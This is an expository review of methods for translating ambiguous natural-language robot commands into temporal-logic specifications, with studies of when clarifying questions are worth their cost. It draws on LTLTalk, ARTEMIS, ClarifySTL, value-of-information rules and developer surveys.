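The researchers tried SynthTL on the rules for three modules of a bus that connects the parts of a chip, using descriptions of 268 to 643 words. With GPT-4, each module took 81 to 117 checks and 16 to 37 corrections, and the corrected pieces averaged about 3% of the length of the full formula. SynthTL produced a correct formula in all six runs, three with GPT-4 and three with GPT-3.5. nl2spec produced no correct formula, although it started with correct pieces.

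Neither display would necessarily reveal that the errand's order is wrong. The phrase "the pharmacy and the bank" would appear next to F p ∧ F b, and a user who wants the pharmacy first could easily read the formula as requiring that order.

### Showing a behaviour

Users can judge whether a robot's behaviour fits a command without knowing formal logic. *Interactive Synthesis of Temporal Specifications from Examples and Natural Language* (Gavran, Darulova and Majumdar, 2020) presents LTLTalk, a tool for a simulated robot that crosses dry and wet tiles and picks up coloured shapes. The user types a command and steers the robot through it once. A solver then proposes five formulas that fit the demonstration, favouring those that match the words. LTLTalk takes the two it ranks highest, finds a trace that satisfies only one of them, and asks the user whether that behaviour fits the command. It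 looks for a short trace in a simple world so that the user has little to inspect.

The candidates for "take one red item from (7,4)" included taking one red item, one item of any colour, every red item, and every red item after crossing water. LTLTalk first showed the robot picking up a green triangle. The user said no, which ruled out "one item of any colour". It then showed the robot taking one of two red items without crossing water. The user said yes, which left only "one red item".

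Gavran and colleagues tested LTLTalk on ten tasks, running each five times. It found the right formula in 38 of the 50 runs and asked 2.4 questions on average. Before it asked any questions, its top-ranked candidate was right in only 15 runs.

The same method can settle the order of the pharmacy and the bank, for which there were four formulas: unordered, sequenced, ordered and "strictly later". A good first question is whether the robot may go to the bank, then the pharmacy, then the bank again. The unordered and sequenced formulas accept this trace, and the other two reject it. One more trace then finishes:

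| Bank, pharmacy, bank | Next trace to ask about | If the user allows it | If the user rejects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| allowed | {b}, {p} | unordered | sequenced |
| rejected | {p, b} | ordered | strictly later |

Comparing the formulas in pairs may take three questions. For example, the system might first compare the unordered and sequenced formulas by showing the trace {b}, {p}, which only the unordered one accepts. A "no" from the user rules out that formula and leaves three. The second question may also rule out only one, so the system needs a third to choose between the last two.

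Pairwise comparison can still take fewer questions on average. If the unordered formula has a probability of 0.6, the sequenced one 0.2 and the other two 0.1 each, pairwise comparison finishes after one question 60% of the time and needs 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.6 questions on average, compared with two for the balanced method.

### Halving a long list

Language models can produce hundreds of candidates, and then the worst case matters more. Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Requirements Formalization*, built a system called ARTEMIS, which looks for the trace t that maximises

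min(number of candidates that accept t, number that reject t).

At least that many candidates drop out whatever the user answers. If each answer removes half of the remaining candidates, n candidates take about log₂ n questions, whereas pairwise comparison can take n − 1.

Checking every possible pattern of acceptance would be too slow, since n candidates have 2ⁿ patterns, so ARTEMIS first determines which candidates imply or exclude one another. The four ordering formulas would have 16 patterns, but only five can occur because each formula implies the next weaker one. ARTEMIS also splits long lists of candidates into groups of at most ten before it searches.

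Some lists of candidates can't be halved because no trace satisfies two candidates at once, so each "no" removes only one. A trip to three separate places can be made in six orders, and finding the right one by showing traces can take five questions. Asking "Which stop comes first?" and then "Which comes next?" would settle it in two.

Mendoza and colleagues prove that ARTEMIS needs about log n questions for nearly all possible sets of n candidates when n is large. This is only limited reassurance, because the proof counts all sets equally, while a model's candidates for one sentence tend to be similar. They provide better evidence with an experiment on 218 real requirements, mostly for medical ventilators, robots in the nuclear industry, indoor positioning and aircraft. Gemini 2.5 Flash generated up to 1,000 candidates for each requirement, and software simulated the user by checking every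 trace against an expert's formula.

LTLTalk's pairwise method needed as many as 93 traces for a single requirement, while ARTEMIS never needed more than 11. ARTEMIS reduced the number of traces by an average factor of 1.74 across all requirements, and 2.52 for those with more than ten candidates. Generating the traces took 19 seconds on average, but more than 40 minutes in the slowest case.

### Asking about one part at a time

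A user may reject a trace for a reason that has nothing to do with the question. If a trace about the order of the stops also crosses the park, a "no" could mean the user objects to the order or to the park. ARTEMIS avoids this by splitting the command into parts and showing only the propositions that matter for one part.

It does so with a proxy, a formula that captures the meaning of one part of the command using only that part's propositions. For every version of the rest of the command, there must be some background against which the full formula and the proxy agree. In the errand, the background can be a trip that never enters the park. On such a trip, (¬b U p) ∧ F b ∧ G ¬k agrees with (¬b U p) ∧ F b, so an answer about the two shops applies to the full formula.

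The paper's main example is an aircraft autopilot that must pull up when a sensor exceeds its limit. One candidate requires the pull-up at the next moment:

G(¬fail ∧ limit → X pullup)

If nothing fails and the sensor exceeds its limit only at the first moment, this formula reduces to X pullup. The user can therefore judge traces that show only the timing of the pull-up. ARTEMIS identified the right formula for that part from nine candidates using three traces.

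Proxies also cover phrases that have no subformula of their own. In 101 of the requirements, words such as "upon" or "while" changed the formula in ways that SynthTL's tree could not represent, and SynthTL translated none of these requirements correctly. With Gemini, ARTEMIS produced a plausible formula for 61% of them within ten attempts.

Splitting the errand into parts makes each trace simpler but doesn't reduce the number of questions. The errand's twelve distinct formulas need at least four yes-or-no answers in the worst case, with or without proxies. No trace can show whether the café stop is a wish or merely permitted, because both readings accept the same trips. To find out, the system could show two acceptable trips, one with the café and one without, and ask which the user prefers.

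### Asking in words

Asking about traces is a slow way to find a missing number. A system could find a deadline between 1 and 64 minutes by asking whether arriving after 32 minutes is acceptable, then after 16 or 48, and so on, but this takes six answers, while asking "By when?" takes one.

ClarifySTL, the system by Fang and colleagues, asks its questions in words. It first looks for vagueness (missing information) and then for ambiguity. At each stage, a detector determines whether a question is needed, a second component writes it, and a language model rewrites the requirement to include the answer. This repeats until the detector finds no more problems, and then the system writes an STL formula.

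The vagueness detector is a small language model, LLaMA 3-8B, trained to spot missing times, missing numbers and unclear conditions. The ambiguity detector uses the same model to turn each sentence into a list of numbers, then trains a small network on top. Training compares a sentence x with x⁺, a second encoding of the same sentence with some values randomly dropped, and with x⁻, a sentence from the other class. If E is the network's output, training minimises

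max(‖E(x) − E(x⁺)‖ − ‖E(x) − E(x⁻)‖ + 1, 0).

This pushes ambiguous and clear sentences apart, and a classifier then decides which group a new sentence belongs to.

The training examples come from AmbiEval. GPT-4o created the ambiguous versions by deleting time limits, replacing "speed exceeds 50" with "speed is high", or replacing a signal's name with "it". Two people with STL experience confirmed that these versions had several meanings.

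The detectors were right 89% to 93% of the time across AmbiEval and two older STL data sets, DeepSTL and STL-DivEn. On AmbiEval's ambiguity test, general models such as GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet scored between 43% and 55%, and three computer science students with some training in STL scored 72%. The detectors' AmbiEval result is inflated because GPT-4o made the test sentences the same way as the training sentences. The other two results are more informative, but rules generated the sentences in DeepSTL and language models wrote most of those in STL-DivEn, so neither result shows how well the detectors would handle an errand described by someone in a hurry.

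ClarifySTL writes a question about an ambiguity by sampling several STL formulas, translating them back into English, and having GPT-4o compare these descriptions with the original sentence. Three graduate students judged whether the questions targeted the right part of the sentence. They approved 94.6% of GPT-4o's questions when it compared English descriptions, 67.1% when it compared the formulas themselves, and 45.6% when it worked from a simple prompt. Three sampled formulas were about enough, and many more made the questions slightly worse. As with other uses of sampling, the method is weak when all the samples follow one reading, because GPT-4o then has little to ask about.

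### What ClarifySTL's questions achieved

Ten graduate students and researchers, each with at least three years of STL experience, answered the questions. Three of them handled each defective requirement, and their answers led to matching formulas 87.2% of the time. However, they were answering about sentences from a data set, not something they wanted done.

The main score, formula accuracy, is the share of symbols that match the reference formula position by position. KGST, the best earlier translator, never generates questions. The general models generated their questions from a single simple prompt.

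| System | DeepSTL, no questions | DeepSTL, with questions | STL-DivEn, no questions | STL-DivEn, with questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGST | 52.8% | – | 57.2% | – |
| ClarifySTL | – | 67.1% | – | 70.7% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 40.1% | 45.7% | 55.4% | 54.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.8% | 40.6% | 56.8% | 53.7% |
| GPT-4o | 30.8% | 34.9% | 55.2% | 53.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33.0% | 38.7% | 51.9% | 50.3% |
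| GPT-4o mini | 28.7% | 32.6% | 52.8% | 49.8% |

ClarifySTL scored 14.31 percentage points higher than KGST on DeepSTL and 13.50 points higher on STL-DivEn. The paper's abstract gives 13.92 and 12.57, which don't match its results table. All five general models did worse on STL-DivEn when they asked questions than when they didn't. Fang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that interactive methods do better, which is true only on DeepSTL. A likely reason for the drop on STL-DivEn is that these models were poor at telling which sentences were ambiguous. They probably asked about clear sentences, and each rewrite of a clear sentence could introduce a mistake.

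Formula accuracy is also a crude measure of meaning. For the errand, F p ∧ F b ∧ F ¬k would score 89% because it shares eight of its nine symbols with the correct formula, although it lets the robot drive through the park. F b ∧ F p ∧ G ¬k would score only 78%, even though it is equivalent to the correct formula. Fang and colleagues therefore also measured how often two formulas both accepted or both rejected a sampled signal. By that measure, ClarifySTL scored 82.7% and 84.9% on the two data sets, 11 to 12 points above KGST.

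Human judges rated ClarifySTL's formulas correct for 91.5% to 98.4% of the defective requirements, depending on the defect and the data set, compared with 61.1% to 82.4% for Claude 4 Sonnet with the simple prompt. Some of this advantage may come from ClarifySTL's translator, which the researchers trained on the same two data sets, rather than from its questions.

The paper's own worked example shows that a good answer can get lost on the way to the formula. The original requirement was that if signal x₁ exceeds 0.2 between seconds 10 and 150, signal x₂ will decrease "for the next 30 seconds". After two questions, the clarified version said that x₂ will "decrease 0.5" for 30 seconds from the first time x₁ exceeds 0.2. The final formula was

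F[10,150](x₁ > 0.2) → G[0,30](x₂ < 0.5).

If x₁ first exceeds 0.2 at second 100, the clarified sentence applies to seconds 100 to 130, but the formula restricts x₂ during seconds 0 to 30. The formula also requires x₂ to be below 0.5, whereas the sentence seems to mean that x₂ falls by 0.5. To start the 30 seconds at the crossing, the G would have to be inside the operator that detects the crossing. Showing the user one signal that satisfies the final formula could have exposed the mistake, so it makes sense to follow questions in words with at least one question about behaviour.

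### Adding a demonstration

Earlier robotics work with STL typically required users to write the formulas themselves, which is hard for non-experts. DialogueSTL, the system in *Interactive Learning from Natural Language and Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic* (2022), instead combines a command in ordinary language with the user's clarifications and a few demonstrations.

A demonstration helps only if it rules out at least one candidate formula. A trip to the pharmacy and then the bank fits all four ordering formulas, while the reverse trip fits only the unordered one.

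LTLTalk learns more from each demonstration by assuming that it contains nothing unnecessary, so the task must be incomplete until the last step. A single demonstration of bank, pharmacy, bank then identifies the sequenced formula, because the trip violates the ordered and "strictly later" formulas and would already have satisfied the unordered one at the pharmacy. But the assumption would mislead the system if the user had only passed the bank on the way home.

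A language model can also answer some of the questions in the user's place. In *L\*LM* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues, 2025), a model uses the task description to label particular behaviours as acceptable or not, and a learner combines these labels with demonstrations to build an automaton. This reduced the number of demonstrations needed. If the command is ambiguous, however, the model would answer according to its default reading, even though the user needs to choose which reading is meant.

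### Questions that users misread

"Is that all right?" can be ambiguous. A user may reject a trip to the bank, the pharmacy, and the bank again because the second bank visit wastes time, even though the trip would meet their needs. The system would then wrongly discard the unordered and sequenced formulas. A clearer question would be "If the robot did this, would the errand still count as done, even if it took longer?"

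Questions in words can repeat the ambiguity they are supposed to resolve. If asked "Should the robot avoid the park while going to the café?", a speaker who wants the ban to apply only on that trip would say yes, and so would one who wants it to apply at all times. If asked "May the robot cross the park on its way to the bank?", the first speaker would say yes and the second would say no.

Poor questions also prolong the dialogue. When Fang and colleagues replaced one of ClarifySTL's two question writers with a simple prompt, the average number of rounds per requirement rose from 3.7 to at least 6.0, and formula accuracy on DeepSTL fell from 67.1% to about 62%. They suspect that people answered the weaker questions less accurately. The people answering were STL experts, so ordinary users would probably struggle more.

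One wrong answer can permanently remove the right formula. If a user has an independent 10% chance of misjudging each trace, two answers are both correct 81% of the time, but eleven are all correct only 31% of the time. The experiment with ARTEMIS couldn't reveal this problem because its simulated user never made mistakes.

A system can allow for mistaken answers by lowering the weight of a formula that conflicts with an answer instead of deleting it. For example, the four ordering formulas might start with equal weights, with an assumed error rate of 10% per answer. After the user allows the route bank-pharmacy-bank and rejects bank-pharmacy, the sequenced formula has a probability of 0.75, and each of the others has about 0.08. If choosing the wrong formula would be serious, the system can ask one more question before choosing.

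Hints are safer than labels in this respect. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, let the user explain in words what is wrong with a candidate formula, such as a missing event or two events in the wrong order. When their system used hints only to decide which formulas to compare first, wrong hints never kept it from finding the right formula. Correct hints reduced the number of questions by up to 16%.

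### When no candidate is right

A series of distinguishing questions can produce a wrong formula without any sign of an error. Suppose the speaker needs the robot to visit the bank first, which none of the four ordering formulas requires. The speaker accepts "bank, pharmacy, bank" and also "bank, pharmacy", so the system selects the unordered formula, which allows the robot to go to the pharmacy first.

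The system missed the problem because it asked only about traces on which the candidates disagree. All four formulas accept visiting the pharmacy and then the bank, so the system never asked about that trip. It should also show the user the trip the robot is about to make. If the user rejects that trip, every candidate is wrong.

LTLTalk had a similar problem with the command "get one item from (1, 2) and one from (3, 1)", which was meant to allow either order. The intended formula exceeded the default length limit, so it was never a candidate, and LTLTalk still asked the user three questions on average. With a higher limit, it returned a shorter formula that fitted everything the user had shown but required the order used in the demonstration. A second demonstration fixed the error.

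Generating more candidates doesn't always help. Mendoza and colleagues got no plausible formula from 1,000 attempts for 14% of their requirements. They added an expert's formula to every list before counting questions, so ARTEMIS's maximum of 11 questions applies only when the list contains a correct formula.

Roy and Huang's learner considers every formula up to a certain size instead of depending on a language model's list. It starts with the smallest formulas and moves on to larger ones, keeping the user's earlier answers. In tests with 36 target formulas and a simulated user, it always found the target when it compared all the remaining candidates, which numbered up to 5.1 million. It needed ten labelled traces to start and an average of 6.2 more, or 2.5 more when it showed only behaviour possible in a known environment. The learner can also check its final formula on fresh random traces.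 A formula that is wrong on more than a tenth of such traces has at most a 5% chance of matching the user's judgement on 29 in a row.

That is a lot of labelling for one errand, so a translator would do better to start with its own candidates and widen the search only if the user rejects them all. When that happens, SynthTL has the user write the missing piece, while ClarifySTL asks the user to restate an answer that didn't help. For someone who can't write logic, "What would be wrong with this trip?" is probably the most useful question.

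The answer may reveal that the formula needs a new proposition. If the user replies "It never picked up my prescription", no formula over p, b, c and k can express what they want, however many traces they label. Someone must first define a proposition for having the prescription and give the robot a way to detect it.

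## When is a question worth its cost?

A translator can turn almost any difference between two formulas into a question, but every question takes the user's time, and many wrong guesses do little harm. Decision theorists worked out in the 1960s how to weigh that harm against the time. Information is worth as much as it improves the decision that follows, so a robot should ask when the expected loss an answer would avoid is greater than the burden of asking.

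Suppose the speaker needs the pharmacy first with probability 0.7 and the bank first with probability 0.3, and the wrong order wastes ten minutes. The robot's best guess is to go to the pharmacy first, which wastes 0.3 × 10 = 3 minutes on average. A reliable answer would remove that loss, so the robot should ask the question if doing so takes less than three minutes. If the answer is wrong one time in ten, perhaps because the speaker misheard the question, an average loss of 0.1 × 10 = 1 minute remains. The question is then worth asking only if it takes less than two minutes.

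In general, the robot should ask when L_now − L_after > c, where c is the cost of the question and

L_now = min over π of Σ P(φ) L(φ, π)

L_after = Σ P(y) · [min over π of Σ P(φ | y) L(φ, π)].

The first sum runs over the candidate formulas φ, and L(φ, π) is the loss from plan π if φ is the right formula. In the second line, the outer sum runs over the possible answers y, and the robot picks the best plan for each answer. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) write the same rule with gains instead of losses in *Value of Information*. Their agent applies the rule again after each answer and stops when no question is worth its cost.

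A robot should ask a question only if the answer could change its plan. If the speaker needs the pharmacy first with probability 0.95 and answers are wrong one time in ten, the reply "bank first" is more likely to be a mistake (0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095) than the truth (0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045). The robot should go to the pharmacy first whatever it hears, so it has no reason to ask. *CAPTURE* (2026), a paper on personalised agents, gives the simplest version of the trade-off between asking and guessing. If a wrong act has a loss of 1, an agent that always asks and obeys the answer has an expected loss of κ + ε, where κ is the loss from asking and ε is the error rate of the answers. Asking is better than guessing only if the probability of a wrong guess is greater than κ + ε.

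The robot should also measure the value of an answer against the best plan it has without asking, which may not follow the most likely reading. In the earlier cash and medicine example, only 30% of speakers would have wanted the robot to go to the bank first, but that plan had the lowest average loss, 14, so a question there is worth up to 14.

This rule differs from asking whenever uncertainty is high. Two equally likely readings carry one bit of uncertainty, but asking which is right has no value if one quick trip satisfies both. A reading with a probability of only 0.02 can justify a question if ignoring it would waste 200 minutes, since the expected loss is 0.02 × 200 = 4 minutes.

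### The rule with simulated users

Dong and colleagues had language models estimate the probabilities and predict the user's answers. In one test, the agent had to identify an animal from a list of 100 or a disease from a list of 15, and a correct diagnosis earned ten times as much as a correct animal. They compared the rule with agents that asked a fixed number of questions or stopped at a confidence threshold, and chose the best setting of those agents for each cost. These are the average rewards with Gemini 2.5 Flash:

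| Cost per question | Value-of-information rule | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (never asks) |

The rule did well without tuning when the cost of asking was low, but at the highest cost it did worse than never asking. With accurate estimates, it should do at least as well as never asking on average, because it can always decline to ask. The model probably overestimated how much its questions would help.

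*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) grades agents without such estimates. Its benchmark poses each decision as an optimisation problem, so a solver can compute exactly how much each missing fact could change the best decision. A planner could do something similar with candidate formulas by finding the best trip for each one and calculating what that trip would lose if another formula were the intended one.

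Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Clarify When Necessary*, tested whether models can pick out the requests that most need a clarifying question. They let a system clarify only a fixed share of its inputs and measured how much its accuracy improved. To choose well, the system has to tell whether it is uncertain because the request is ambiguous or because it doesn't know the answer. If a user asks who won the US Open, asking "Which event?" doesn't help a model that knows none of the winners.

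INTENT-SIM has the model write a clarifying question and simulate ten user replies. It then groups the replies by meaning and computes the entropy across the groups. For a question about how many Grammy Awards Whitney Houston has, 80% of the simulated replies meant awards won and 20% meant nominations, so the entropy is 0.72 bits.

INTENT-SIM had the highest AUROC in four of six combinations of model and task, but its scores were only between 0.50 and 0.63, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. In its best case, GPT-3 answering factual questions, clarifying 30% of the inputs brought 49% of the improvement available from clarifying them all. Choosing inputs at random would bring 30%, and choosing them by ordinary entropy over the model's answers also brought 49%. The models are several generations old. The test conditions were also favorable, because another model wrote the questions and answers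 after being given the full list of interpretations.

### When the user can correct a mistake

The calculation changes if the speaker can call the robot back. Suppose a correction takes two minutes in all and the speaker notices every mistake in time. Guessing wastes 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 minutes on average, so a question that takes a minute is no longer worthwhile. If the speaker notices only half of the mistakes, guessing wastes 0.3 × (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10) = 1.8 minutes on average, so the question is worthwhile. Robots' mistakes are often hard to notice, since a trip in the wrong order looks like a normal errand.

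*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a system that compares the value of asking now with the value of acting now and perhaps receiving a correction. In a test on ambiguous factual questions with a simulated user, REVOIR needed fewer questions and corrections in total when the user could correct wrong answers than when its first answer was final. The total rose for every other method in the test.

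REVOIR was also tested in simulated kitchens, where the user had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk, and mistakes could not be undone. It satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences when it had examples of other users. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Even an agent that always asked did about six points worse than REVOIR. Another version of REVOIR chose its questions by how much uncertainty they would remove. It was tested only on the factual questions, where it asked up to 2.8 times as many clarifying questions as the original for about the same accuracy.

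A clarifying question is more worthwhile when a mistake cannot be undone. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that 0.8% of actions by Anthropic customers' agents were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified nearly a million actions to produce this estimate. About half were in software engineering, where most work keeps old versions that can be restored. A delivery robot cannot undo a drive through the park, so it should ask about more of the ambiguities in its commands.

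### Several questions in a row

A robot that judges questions one at a time can ask too few. Suppose it doesn't know which of two prescriptions to collect or which of two people should receive it. All four combinations are equally likely, and any mistake carries a penalty of 10. Guessing fails three times in four, for an average penalty of 7.5. One answer lowers that average by 2.5, to 5. If each question carries a penalty of 3, the robot will not ask the first one, even though asking both would bring the total penalty down to 6.

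But the second answer would lower the loss from 5 to 0. Asking both questions costs 6 and removes a loss of 7.5, for a net gain of 1.5. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that REVOIR looks only one step ahead and can miss such cases. The robot could consider pairs of questions, or combine them in one message, such as "Which prescription, and who is it for?"

The opposite mistake is to keep asking after the useful questions have run out. In Dong and colleagues' tests, agents that asked a fixed number of questions did better as that number increased, then worse. The researchers penalized every question equally, which they describe as a simplification. A tenth question probably annoys people more than the first, so the penalty should perhaps rise with each one.

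### Asking early or midway

A robot does not have to ask everything before it leaves. It may learn the answer on the way, for instance by finding the café closed. But a late answer can't change what the robot has already done. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, express this as a limit:

value at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t)),

where C(t) is the share of the actions so far that depended on the missing information.

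They removed details from tasks for software agents and supplied them partway through, as if the user had just remembered. The agents did not have to notice that anything was missing. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded, for short tasks with online tools (MCP-Atlas) and for repairs to real programs (SWE-Bench Pro):

| Missing detail | Known from the start | After 10% | After 50% | After 90% | Never supplied |
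|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 80% | 78% | 44% | 39% | 40% |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 57% | 46% | 36% | 25% | 33% |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 83% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 46% |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 83% | 100% | 79% | 75% | 63% |
| Constraint, SWE-Bench Pro | 81% | 81% | 74% | 68% | 56% |

On MCP-Atlas, knowing the goal lost nearly all its value by the middle of the task. Agents could partly make up for a missing input (a detail such as which data to use) by exploring.

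On SWE-Bench Pro, even the latest answers helped with goals, inputs and constraints, which contradicts the statement in the paper's abstract that any clarification after the midpoint does worse than none. On MCP-Atlas, the gap between 25% and 33% is about two of 28 cases. But late answers do waste more work. On a third set of office tasks, up to 21.7% of the actions taken before an answer at the 90% point served no purpose in the completed task.

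For the errand, the formula shows how long each question can wait. The robot must settle the order before its first stop and the scope of the park ban before it enters the park, but the question about the café can wait. If the speaker takes ten minutes to reply, the robot should send each question ten minutes before it needs the answer and keep driving while it waits.

### Do questions improve a formal specification?

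*Eliciting Specifications* (Allaham, Vempaty and colleagues, October 2026) followed the answers to questions through to formal specifications. It used Lean, a language in which software checks proofs and statements about programs. Each of its 189 tasks described a small program in English, and the specification had to state which inputs the program may receive (the precondition) and what its output must satisfy (the postcondition).

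In the baseline, a model wrote the Lean specification directly from the description. In the other runs, an agent first asked up to three or up to ten questions and rewrote the description using the answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 asked the questions and also played the developer who answered them. This simulated developer had the reference specification and the tests, but could not reply in Lean code. The table shows the share of tasks with a correct specification, with 95% confidence intervals for the change in percentage points:

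| Model that wrote the Lean | No questions | Up to 3 questions | Change | Up to 10 questions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.3% | 57.7% | −2.6 (−10.1 to 4.8) | 56.1% | −4.2 (−12.2 to 3.7) |
| GPT-5.6 | 59.3% | 65.6% | +6.3 (0.0 to 12.7) | 65.6% | +6.3 (0.0 to 12.7) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59.8% | 64.6% | +4.8 (−0.5 to 10.1) | 64.6% | +4.8 (−1.1 to 10.6) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.5% | 64.0% | +0.5 (−5.8 to 6.9) | 60.3% | −3.2 (−10.6 to 4.2) |

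None of the eight changes is statistically significant at the 5% level. The gains with GPT-5.6 come closest, with p-values of 0.065 and 0.073. The intervals account for variation between tasks but not between repeated runs of the same model. Each pairing also had its own dialogues, so the differences between rows may come from the questions as well as from the model that wrote the Lean.

The totals hide many changes in both directions. When Sonnet 4.6 did everything and could ask up to three questions, clarification fixed 24 tasks and broke 29. Fewer of its specifications were valid Lean afterwards (147 instead of 162), although a larger share of the valid ones was correct (74% instead of 70%). Most of the damage was in the postconditions. The fuller descriptions seem to have been harder to translate, much as ClarifySTL lost a good answer when translating it into a formula. A robot should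 include this risk when it estimates the chance that an answer leads to the wrong plan.

In the best result, the GPT-5.6 pairing had a limit of three questions per task. It asked an average of 2.61, or about 493 in all, and gained 12 correct specifications, which is 41 questions for each extra success. Raising the limit to ten increased the total to about 1,310 questions, or 109 for each extra success, because the gain was still 12. On these figures, asking up to three questions is worthwhile only if avoiding one wrong specification matters more than avoiding 41 questions.

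Real users might gain less. In one dialogue, the agent asked how many separate conditions the postcondition should have, and the simulated developer listed all five. Few people could answer that about their own request. The original specification also had not been shown to be wrong. The checker could not confirm it, and the answer led the model to a version that the checker could confirm, so some of the measured gain has nothing to do with ambiguity.

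### What a question costs real people

These experiments use simulated users, which never lose patience. A real person has to wait while the robot stands idle and turn their attention back to the errand, and may be annoyed by a question whose answer seemed obvious. Repeated needless questions may also make people trust the robot less and ignore its next message.

Most of the measurements come from programmers. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research in which developers took 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an on-screen interruption while fixing a bug, and 30 to 60 minutes during architecture or security work. If clarifying questions were as disruptive, the three-minute question in the first example would take far too much time if asked at the wrong moment. These recovery times are probably too high for someone who answers "pharmacy first" on a phone.

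Timing also affects how users receive an interruption. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026) reports a five-day field study in which an AI tool made 229 unprompted offers of help to 18 developers. They received the offers better just after saving a finished piece of work than when they already had a specific task in mind, and one compared the unwelcome offers to advertising. Eight kept using the tool after the study ended. These offers were suggestions rather than questions, and users may be more patient with an agent that cannot continue without an answer.

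There are fewer studies of robots. *ProCompNav* (2026) put people in front of a simulated robot searching rooms for an object. In one experiment, the robot asked three yes-or-no questions, either all together after a long wait or at intervals after a short one, and participants chose the style they preferred. This kind of comparison can improve how a robot asks, but it doesn't show how many questions people will accept. The twelve-person study in *From Assumptions to Actions* gives only an upper limit, since a message before every physical action was too much.

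No published study seems to have measured the burden of a clarifying question about a robot's errand, so a designer has to estimate it or let users set it. A survey in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) gives some support for letting users set it. It asked 203 developers who use coding agents how independently they let the agents work on 11 kinds of task. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in their answers, while differences between kinds of task explained 2.1%. A single value for each type of errand would miss most of this kind of variation.

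### Do agents ask too little?

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 real programming sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share them. In these sessions, Anthropic's agent Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns, and users interrupted it or pushed back against its work in 50.2%.

Developers also say they want more questions. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous, and 65% wanted a check before changes to critical or security-sensitive code. The most common reason developers gave for stepping in was that the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction (65%). Of those who gave this reason, 66% wanted agents to pause over ambiguous instructions, compared with 40% of the others.

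In controlled tests with simulated users, some models also asked rarely or late. Gulati and colleagues gave three models 100 incomplete office tasks each and a way to contact the user. Gemini 3 Flash never asked, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of sessions and GPT-5.2 in 52%. When they asked, Claude's first question came on average 50% of the way through and GPT-5.2's came 43% of the way through, too late for most missing goals. Newer models may behave differently, but more thinking does not seem to solve the problem. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions when its reasoning effort was set above low.

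Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, and it encourages other developers to do the same, but it does not say how serious a doubt must be to justify a question. In its data from 500,000 Claude Code sessions, Claude asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. In SWE-chat, people interrupted slightly more often than Claude asked. The two datasets cover different populations and may also define a question differently, since Anthropic's reasons for stopping include requests for passwords and test results. Only 13% of the stops in Anthropic's data were to clarify a vague or incomplete request, while 35% were to offer a choice between approaches.

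### Or too much?

Supervising agents already takes a lot of effort. In the same survey, 63% of developers rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding, although most said that agents reduced their workload overall. When agents asked for permission to act, 64% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Among developers who reviewed code carefully, the figure was almost as high, at 61%. These are self-reports about permission requests, and "May I run this command?" is easier to answer without thinking than "Which pharmacy?" But a user who gets used to pressing "yes" may also press it without looking closely when a robot shows a trip and asks whether it is acceptable.

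Anthropic's records show that new users let Claude Code act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% among users after 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they seem to prefer stepping in when something goes wrong to approving each step.

Many of the questions agents ask are poor. KnowNo asked for clarification on half of the clear instructions in Liang and colleagues' test, and Gemini 2.5 Pro questioned a reliable speaker almost as often as an unreliable one. In the office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked more than twice as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5 but succeeded in only 3% of sessions, compared with Claude's 11%. The models differ in other ways, so the extra questions may not explain the lower success rate. In the Lean study, some pipelines appeared to do worse after asking, even with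 a developer who knew the right answer.

The 50% figure from SWE-chat does not show that half of all turns needed a question, because pushback includes bug reports and rejections of bad work, which no question would have prevented. Suppose, as a guess, that a quarter of the 46% of turns with pushback came from a misunderstanding that a question could have prevented. Asking before every turn would then help in 11.5% of turns, and would be worthwhile only if a misunderstanding were at least about nine times as disruptive as a question. If the agent could pick turns where half the questions prevented a misunderstanding, twice as disruptive would be enough.

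Both complaints can therefore be true of the same agent, and changing how often it asks would reduce one but worsen the other. The first complaint is more pressing for translators into temporal logic, because most of them cannot ask questions at all. A designer who adds questions can record how often an answer changes the robot's plan. If answers hardly ever change it, the questions aren't worth asking, even if every user is willing to answer them.
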